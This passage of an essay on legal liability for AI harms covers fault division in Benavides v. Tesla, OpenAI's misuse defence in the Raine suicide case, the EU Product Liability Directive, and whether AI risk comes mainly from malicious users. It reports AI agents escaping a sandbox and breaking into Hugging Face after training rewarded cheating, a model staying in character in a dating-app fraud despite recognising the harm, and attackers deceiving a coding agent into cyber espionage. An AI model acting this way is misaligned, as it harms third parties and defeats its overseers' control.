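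By the same reasoning, a developer should have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee a user wording a request vaguely or giving an agent too much access. A user who only asked for a gym class has not misused the agent, so the developer cannot plead misuse.

### Later acts that excuse the maker, and those that don't

Juries ordinarily decide whether a later act supersedes an earlier wrong, as a federal judge noted in *Jensen et al v. EXC Incorporated et al*, a case about a fatal road collision. Jurors are more likely to excuse the earlier wrongdoer if the later act was extraordinary, and a deliberate crime often counts as extraordinary.

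An important exception is that a defendant who had a duty to guard against a certain kind of act can't use that act to excuse a failure to guard against it. If a hotel gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger robs the guest, the robbery doesn't excuse the hotel, because preventing robberies is one reason hotels control their keys. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule even when the later act is criminal.

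The exception matters for prompt injection. If a developer had a duty to protect people from instructions planted in what an agent reads, it could hardly argue that the attacker's instruction superseded its failure to do so. Establishing that duty is difficult because courts have not settled how much protection developers owe to strangers.

A developer might also argue that the agent's own decision was the superseding cause. California's AB 316 blocks a version of that argument, but most states have no such law. In those states, the exception for acts the defendant had to guard against is still a good answer. OpenAI's sandbox existed to stop agents from reaching outside systems, so the company had to guard against an agent's escape.

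### Dividing the loss in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and was the fault of a distracted driver.

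Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) considered whether McGee's admitted carelessness should end the case. Tesla had said that the steering function of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was only for highways and limited-access roads. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the car could detect what kind of road it was on, but Tesla let drivers use Autopilot elsewhere anyway. Tesla replied that drivers were responsible for choosing where to use it. But Tesla already blocked Autopilot when a seat belt was unfastened or a door was open, so it didn't leave every safety decision to drivers. Judge Beth Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes and that McGee was not necessarily the only one, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

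In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums that Tesla must pay, and dividing them by 0.33 gives the full losses:

| $ million | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | 59.1 | 70.0 | 129.1 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.6 | 46.9 | 86.5 |
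| Tesla's 33% | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

Blaming the driver therefore saved Tesla $86.5 million in compensation, even though it lost the case. The victims had already settled with McGee, and they can't collect the rest of his share from Tesla.

The same percentages would have helped Tesla far more if McGee himself had been the plaintiff. In a state that only reduces an award by the plaintiff's share of fault, he would have received $3.3 million for $10 million of harm. But Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would receive nothing, and that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following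 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that Tesla won the first such case to reach trial, which involved a driver who had been drinking.

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. It also warned that makers would abandon safety features if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused one. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

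In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would also brake for hazards that weren't there, and other drivers might hit it from behind. This is a fair point about braking, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Tesla could have switched Autopilot off on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's better reply is about causation, since McGee might have reached for his phone even with Autopilot off.

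Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. Failing that, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensatory award. A cap based on Tesla's $42.6 million share would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, and Tesla would owe roughly $170 million in total. If the cap were based on the full $129.1 million, it would be $387 million and would leave the punitive award unchanged. The driver's fault could therefore reduce Tesla's punishment as well as the compensation it owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

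### A share that nobody can hold

Now suppose McGee had been a blameless passenger in a car without pedals that drove itself through the stop sign. If jurors found the driving system defective, its maker would owe the whole $129.1 million, about three times what Tesla owes in compensation. If they found no defect, the victims might receive nothing. When no user is at fault, the maker can't reduce what it owes by assigning part of the fault to a user, but the victims also have one fewer person to sue, so their compensation depends much more on proving a defect.

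With an AI agent, jurors may feel that much of the fault belongs to the agent. Imagine a $1 million loss, for which they would instinctively assign 60% to the agent, 20% to the developer, 10% to the deployer and 10% to the user. Once they learn that the agent can't hold a share, they have to put its 60% somewhere:

| Party | Instinctive share | Agent's share goes to the developer | Agent's share spread in proportion |
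|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | – | – |
| Developer | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Deployer | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| User | 10% | 10% | 25% |

The user owes $100,000 under one method and $250,000 under the other for the same conduct. Real jurors would divide 100% of the fault among the people and companies on the verdict form rather than follow either formula. They might shift some of the agent's blame to the user or the victim, as mock jurors have done.

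A good reason to give the agent's share to the developer is that an agent's bad decision, like a car's brake failure, could be evidence of a defect. This reason is weaker where the deployer or user helped produce the decision, as the engineer's broad permissions did in the Kiro outage.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

AI companies do plead user misconduct when they can blame a user. Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He took his own life in 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had distributed a defective product that gave their son suicide instructions and had failed to warn parents of known dangers.

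OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to TechSpot, the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also relied on its usage policies, which forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that the company denied causing the death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

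Defence lawyers tend to list every available defence in an answer because they may lose any they leave out, so the list is weak evidence of what OpenAI would stress at trial. The usage policies are also an awkward basis for a plea of unforeseeable use, because a company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has plainly foreseen that someone might. This argument resembles the one about the Texas ignition switch, except that the rule comes from a company's terms rather than a state's traffic law.

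The claim about causation is stronger because it doesn't depend on blaming Raine. If he would have died without ChatGPT, the design did not cause his death, however bad it was. Courts also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, but they made exceptions for defendants with a duty to prevent it, such as hospitals and jails. It is an open question whether a chatbot company has a comparable duty to a teenager who confides in its product.

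The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This objection goes deeper than saying the misuse was foreseeable. The misuse defence treats the user's conduct as independent of the product, but a chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next. The plaintiffs in Benavides made a milder version of this argument when they said Autopilot had made drivers complacent. If a product encourages the conduct its maker complains about, that conduct is partly a result of the design.

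No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, an order dated 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the Raine case with 11 others and stayed them all until a trial judge took over. The Raine family had opposed combining the cases. The petition to combine them blames design choices such as a memory for intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to affirm whatever users feel.

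Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on grounds that make it harder to blame users. His *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to families, while the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and left children addicted.

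A user's carelessness is a poor defence to the deception claim, which concerns what the company told the public. OpenAI has more room to argue superseding cause against the nuisance claim, especially over the shootings, where someone else chose to kill. The state wants court orders as well as money, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The case appears to be at an early stage. Five weeks after suing OpenAI over harm involving its users, Uthmeier sided with Tesla in a case over the same kind of harm, asking the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict against the company.

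### The European approach

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

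A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. This is close to the reasoning in Larsen.

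Judges must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after its release affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore could not defend itself merely by saying that its agent had learned the behaviour later. It could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although some countries may disallow this defence.

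The directive differs most from Benavides in its treatment of third parties. If a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A court can reduce the award only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed Benavides Leon's family and Angulo the full $129.1 million in compensation, and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. If an AI agent injured a stranger, the compensation the manufacturer owed would not depend on how much fault a court assigned to the user, or on whether it could assign the agent's share to anyone.

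The directive would have helped in only some of the incidents of 2026. Only natural persons can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or loss of property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list suffered none of these, but a family in the Raines' position could bring a claim.

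### Whether agents need new rules

Scholars disagree about how far existing liability rules can handle AI agents. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that existing rules largely suffice and that other scholars exaggerate how different AI is from earlier products. Among the scholars the paper cites on the other side, Karni Chagal-Feferkorn proposes a special regime for some AI systems, Alicia Lai proposes legal personhood for them, and Renee Henson would extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

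*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that developers should usually pay for harm because they can prevent it most cheaply, through training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through prices. It also argues that users who understand the risks should bear part of the loss. If a doctor relies on a tool knowing its error rate, holding only the developer liable gives the doctor little reason to be careful and may keep a useful but imperfect tool off the market. Herbosch would hold users more accountable the better they can judge the risk.

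This is a sensible way to divide a loss between a developer and an expert user, but it has two weaknesses. First, patients and bystanders never agreed to the risk, and they may go uncompensated if the user has no money or insurance, unless the developer is liable for the whole amount. Second, a developer may find it cheaper to warn users than to fix the agent. McGee had to accept the limits of Tesla's steering system before he first used it, but he still expected the car to stop. Herbosch concedes that warnings work poorly for complex systems and says responsibility should stay with the developer in such cases.

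Proof is the harder problem. In a negligence case, American judges may apply the Learned Hand test, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a $10,000 safety review would remove a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected saving is $50,000 and the company should have done the review. For a new agent, often nobody outside the company can estimate that probability. A victim must also show that the precaution would have prevented this particular harm, which is hard because even a carefully built agent sometimes fails.

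For this second difficulty, Herbosch borrows a rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's mistake may have taken away a patient's chance of recovery, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. If there was a 30% chance that a missing safeguard caused a $1 million loss, the victim would receive $300,000. The rule may suit AI agents better than patients, because investigators can run the same task many times with and without the safeguard and count the failures. But they would need the developer's model and records, so the rule would be of little use unless courts could make developers provide them.

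The EU directive partly eases the burden of proof in product claims. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. American plaintiffs can demand documents too, but they generally have to prove both the defect and the causal link themselves.

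Some American product law favours victims more than negligence law does. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained in Benavides that a plaintiff in Florida can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing a better design. In other states, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's rule could help people injured by agents, who can hardly be expected to specify how a developer should have trained its model. Herbosch would go further in one respect and treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable however careful it was.

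Herbosch limits these conclusions to the agents of the time and accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary. *Liability for AI Agents* assumes systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, which hardly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later. Existing law can still hold the company behind such agents liable, but the case for leaving part of the loss with an informed user depends on what the user could have known. A user can understand that a diagnostic tool is wrong 5% of the time, but knowing that an agent sometimes breaks into other people's computers is much less useful if the user can't tell which task will prompt it.

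## Risks that may come mainly from malicious users

The third premise of the comparison with cars is that most harm comes from ordinary use. Few of the American drivers who crashed meant to, so carmakers could accuse them of carelessness but hardly of malice. AI developers may have a better case for blaming users, because the premise would fail for AI if the worst disasters were caused by people who intended them, such as a terrorist who starts an epidemic. Developers who talked mainly about malicious users would then be describing the danger accurately.

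### Shares of harm and shares of incidents

A risk is malice-dominated if most of its expected harm comes from people who intend to cause harm. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. Counting incidents is a poor substitute because one attack can do more harm than thousands of accidents.

Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 accidents a year that each do 10 units of harm, and there is also a 1% chance each year that someone uses it for an attack that does 10 million units of harm. The table shows how the share of expected harm that comes from malicious use changes with the assumptions.

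| Assumption | Accidents | Attack | Misalignment | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of an attack | 10,000 | 100,000 | – | 91% |
| 0.01% chance of an attack | 10,000 | 1,000 | – | 9% |
| 1% chance of an attack and 1% chance of an equally costly misalignment catastrophe | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 48% |

In the first row, malice accounts for most of the expected harm, even though every incident is an accident in 99 years out of 100. Expected harm from malice and from accidents is equal when the chance of an attack is 0.1%. In the third row, the attack is as likely and as harmful as in the first, but malice no longer accounts for most of the expected harm. A developer who leaves out misalignment will therefore overstate the share due to malice.

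There is no injury record from which to estimate these probabilities. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, it is 99.9%. Ten years without an attack would hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates, yet malice accounts for 91% of the harm under the first and 9% under the second. Nader could cite five million accidents a year, but people on either side of the argument about AI catastrophes have to rely on forecasts.

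### Intent in car and gun deaths

With cars, it is easy to tell that most deaths are unintended. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, while the New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025, one of the worst vehicle attacks by an American driver, killed 14. Some crashes that look like accidents are suicides, but an implausible number would have to be for intent to be the main cause.

Guns are harder to classify. Of the roughly 47,000 Americans who died from gunshots in 2023, about 58% killed themselves, 38% died in homicides, and around 1% died in accidents. Nearly all these deaths were intentional, but it would be strange to call the people who killed themselves malicious users. The dispute over Adam Raine's death and ChatGPT resembles the suicides much more than it resembles an attack on strangers.

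A user's intent to cause harm also doesn't show that changing the product would fail to prevent it. In the 1960s and 1970s, British gas suppliers replaced poisonous household gas with a much safer kind, mainly for commercial reasons. Suicides in England and Wales fell by about 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in much of Europe. Many people who would have used the gas evidently didn't switch to another method. Malice towards others may be more persistent, but a maker's claim that a determined user would have found another way is still an empirical one that can be wrong.

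### Fraud, sexual images and influence campaigns

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of malicious AI use. More than 100 experts helped prepare it from evidence published before December 2025. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to impersonate relatives and company executives, and some victims have authorised transfers of millions. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. But victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and nobody has reliable figures for how common or costly such fraud is.

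Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to continue the conversations. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so the model could not detect the whole scheme from a single chat. In a few sampled exchanges, however, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning, including harm to users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character. The studio is to blame for the fraud, but the model would have done less damage if it had stopped at that point.

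Nonconsensual sexual images are the clearest case of widespread intentional harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Most "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women. Someone who uses such an app on a classmate is using it as intended, so the maker can't blame the harm on improper use. With general image models, the user does depart from the intended purpose, but developers can still make these images harder to produce by removing sexual content from the training data.

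Influence campaigns have so far had less effect than experiments suggest they could. In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with almost 77,000 participants, conversations with AI moved opinions on policy by about 12 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their services found little sign that people had shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the material flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Getting propaganda in front of people has always been harder than writing it, and those people may also hear the other side.

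Much of the evidence on faked content comes from incident databases, which mostly collect news reports. In the OECD's database, monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen steeply since 2021. That rise could come from more harm or from more journalists looking for it. Sorting the entries by intent would require a strict coding rule like the one in *Whose Risks Count?*. Even perfect sorting would give only the malicious share of reported incidents, which can differ greatly from the malicious share of expected harm.

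### Attackers who leave most of the work to AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and built the system that ran the agent. The AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

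This case had many culpable users, but it doesn't fit the old picture of a person misusing a tool. Someone who wants to run a pedestrian down has to do the driving, whereas these attackers delegated most of the work to the model. They first had to deceive it about the purpose of that work, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such requests. A model that detected the deception and refused would have deprived them of most of their labour, so much of the opportunity to prevent the harm lay in the product.

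Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. In its September 2026 report, the company wrote that the same methods had since spread to ordinary criminals and lone individuals. In one case, people it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised their agents rather than for their technical skill.

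These reports show that malicious use is real and serious, but they can't show how much of the harm it causes. Each developer sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks, but they can't separate AI's effect on how often attacks occur from other causes, such as better detection.

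They also knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no attacker directing them, so anyone estimating how much cyber risk comes from malicious users now has to estimate the risk from misalignment too. The answer could depend on that second estimate, as in the third row of the table.

### Biological attack

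A biological attack is the most plausible candidate for a risk that comes mainly from malicious users, because a disease can spread far beyond the people its maker meant to hurt. There appears to be no recorded attack of this kind in which AI helped, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

The largest published laboratory trial found little sign that AI helps novices with this kind of work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of building a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).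 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. This is evidence against a huge effect from those models, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

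The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

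The two results are compatible if hands-on skill is the bottleneck, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives roughly this explanation. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials on novices may therefore miss the people most likely to benefit. Such trials also go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a newer test of whether Reflection's model helped novices plan such work more than the rival model Kimi K3 did. The test involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance.

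Researchers have to ask people to estimate the probability of an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about what the laboratory trial would find and how its result changed their view of biological risk. Such estimates are probably the best available input for a calculation like the one above, but they are judgements, and an error of a factor of 100 would be enough to reverse the answer.

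Developers struggle to identify malice even though they can read what their users ask. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The users had evaded the company's regional restrictions, and some had disguised their work, but they were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the research could also cause a disaster through a laboratory accident, without any malice. If a company with thousands of a researcher's messages can't tell what the researcher intends, outsiders should not be expected to estimate precisely how much of the risk comes from malicious users.

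### Poisoned capsules and hijacked aircraft

Suppose, though, that malice does dominate. Two older cases show what follows for design.

In autumn 1982, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago, and seven people died. The police never established who did it. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the painkiller, had not poisoned the capsules, but it recalled about 31 million bottles and brought the product back with seals that show whether it has been opened. Within weeks of the deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines.

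In 1986 a woman in New York State died from another poisoned Tylenol capsule, despite the new packaging. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling its non-prescription medicines in capsules and switched to solid tablets, which are much harder to tamper with. Although all the harm had come from malice, both remedies were changes to the product.

Hijacking required measures aimed at passengers as well as at the aircraft. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers targeted more than 130 American planes. From January 1973, airlines had to screen every passenger, and hijackings fell sharply. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, American regulators also made airlines fit strengthened cockpit doors that lock from the inside. Screening is meant to keep dangerous people off the plane, and the doors limit what they can do if they get on.

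The door also has a weakness that matters for AI. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The designers had assumed that danger would come from the cabin, so the door let a dangerous pilot keep out the captain, who might have saved the flight.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

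In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to separate blame from remedy. He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so it matters who can avoid a harm most cheaply. In a later article, he and Jon Hirschoff focused on who is best placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison, which may be someone who did nothing wrong.

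The Tylenol poisoner could have prevented the deaths without spending anything, but the threat of liability was never going to stop him or her, so it would have protected nobody. Shoppers could have inspected their capsules, but they wouldn't have known what to look for. The manufacturer could seal every bottle. If a seal cost 3 cents and the company sold 100 million bottles a year, sealing them would cost $3 million a year. Even without counting the lives saved, the seals would pay for themselves if they prevented one $100 million recall every 33 years.

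For AI, the answer to that question is often the developer. In the 2025 espionage campaign, about 30 organisations each had to defend themselves, while a single company ran the agent attacking them all. The Hugging Face break-in is an even clearer case, because stopping a test is easier than cleaning up after an intrusion.

Sometimes someone other than the developer can take the easiest precaution. A bank that delays unusual transfers may prevent more voice-clone fraud than a developer can, because fraudsters can choose among many voice tools but need a bank to move the money. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model a customer consulted. A developer who points to such measures isn't necessarily avoiding responsibility. The user-misconduct framing goes wrong when it leaves the developer's own easy precautions out of the comparison because someone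 else acted maliciously.

A good precaution against malice, unlike one against accidents, also has to withstand people who study it and try to defeat it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro in January 2025 that the techniques for keeping generative AI safe were "still much too limited and brittle". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted some progress in an update that November, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. When product safeguards are that weak, measures directed at the user become more attractive.

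### Checking and excluding users

Developers can screen users, much as airports screen passengers, by verifying customers' identities, limiting powerful models to approved organisations and banning accounts. These measures work when the danger depends on who the user is, the developer can find that out, and excluded users can't get the same help elsewhere.

Biology meets the first condition. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask the same question, so a filter based only on the question must either block both or allow both. In two of Anthropic's five cases, the filter did little to hinder work on toxins because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. The argument is sound within its scope, and society already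 applies it to explosives and dangerous pathogens.

The second condition is harder to meet. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, the operator returned within days. The company also alleges that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, and that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic moved to another pool. Bans work poorly against an organisation that can buy new identities in bulk, although they work well against someone who needs a particular account.

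The third condition fails even more often. The virology platform sent a competitor's more permissive model requests that Claude would refuse. People can also download open-weight models, whose trained files are public, and run them where no developer can see or ban the user. According to the 2025 update, these models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards. Restricting a new ability therefore mostly gives defenders time to fix weaknesses or governments time to prepare, perhaps a year at that rate.

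That time is valuable, and so is making attackers settle for something worse. Anthropic's filters pushed one researcher who was working on a dangerous virus towards its weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. But security staff need many of the same abilities as attackers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions can slow defence.

None of these checks would stop a misaligned agent. Andrew Bird, who asked for a gym class, would have passed any identity check. OpenAI was the user when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a developer can hardly exclude itself from using its own models. When Claude Mythos 5 targeted strangers on the internet, its user was AISI. Banning an account after such an incident may stop that customer's agent, but the same model keeps running for everyone else.

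Approved access can remove a layer of protection. Developers often switch off some filters for approved customers, who are presumed trustworthy and need the model's full abilities. That is reasonable if the filters exist only to stop malicious users. If they would also have caught a misaligned agent, the approved customer is left with a stronger model and fewer barriers. Limits on which systems an agent can reach, and monitoring that can halt it, would help in both cases because they don't depend on whether the dangerous idea came from a person or from the agent.

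### Why developers warn about attackers

Developers have their own reasons to stress outside attackers. Such warnings make the company look like a guardian, support the case for keeping powerful models under its control, and draw attention away from how it trained them. Anthropic's September report also has a long section on Chinese rivals copying its models, which is a commercial grievance as well as a security problem. Outsiders can check little of the report, partly because the company withholds the names of institutions and biological agents. The National (2026) quoted an X user complaining that Anthropic had again said things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, though one post is poor evidence of public opinion.

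OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the suspicion, because no outside attacker directed those agents. In the report, OpenAI still warns that attackers will refine groups of agents like these and use them deliberately, and it tells other organisations to treat this as a credible near-term threat. A reader could easily finish the report thinking about foreign hackers instead of how OpenAI trained the agents.

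OpenAI's write-up is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, that the company was trying to blame outsiders for the incident. The warning appears in a section of about two pages on security lessons, and much of that section covers defences that would help against any attacker. The next section, on the misalignment of OpenAI's own models, is about six pages long and explains how training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI also concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

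The warning may be true whatever the motive behind it. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Microsoft described one of the Russian hacking methods in Anthropic's September report two months before that report appeared. Bengio and colleagues also find strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but they rely heavily on the companies' own threat reports, so their confirmation is only partly independent. Developers also have a reason not to report misuse, since each case they report is an admission that their product helped.

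A developer's warning becomes an excuse when the developer issues it instead of changing the product. In its plan after the break-in, OpenAI committed to tighter containment, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, and changes to training. Outside investigators with access to its systems can check whether it has made these changes, which is much easier than establishing why it warned about attackers.

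## What the historical parallels predict, and what they cannot

People who compare AI developers with carmakers are predicting four things: developers will blame users, developers will hide faults in their products, mounting injuries will shift the blame to design, and changing the product will work better than urging users to be careful. Each prediction came true in at least one older industry, but each through a different mechanism, so some could fail for AI while others hold.

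### Blaming users

Carmakers could blame drivers because a driver's act came just before the crash, and they wanted to because blaming drivers cost less than redesigning cars. AI companies also blame the user when there is one. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to an engineer, and OpenAI pleaded misuse in the Raine case.

OpenAI had no customer to blame for the Hugging Face break-in and did not look for one, but it did ask others to take more precautions. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers said at a security conference in August that defenders should work harder than attackers at finding their own weaknesses. OpenAI and other technology companies also published a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. According to Lotz, LASST alludes to that letter in its lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

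Companies have blamed bystanders before. Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how American motoring interests popularised the word "jaywalker" in the 1920s, which made pedestrians who crossed the street in the usual way seem at fault when a car hit them. OpenAI's advice is better founded, since weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems did help the agents get in. But it leaves every possible victim paying for protection against tests that one company chose to run. The original prediction is therefore too narrow. Developers blame users where there are any, and otherwise may blame someone else outside the company for not being careful enough.

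### Hiding faults

Tobacco companies could conceal what they knew because much of the research was in their own files, and the risk of lawsuits and lost sales gave them a motive. AI developers have similar control over the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything known about the Hugging Face break-in comes from four sources. OpenAI produced two of them, and the METR investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

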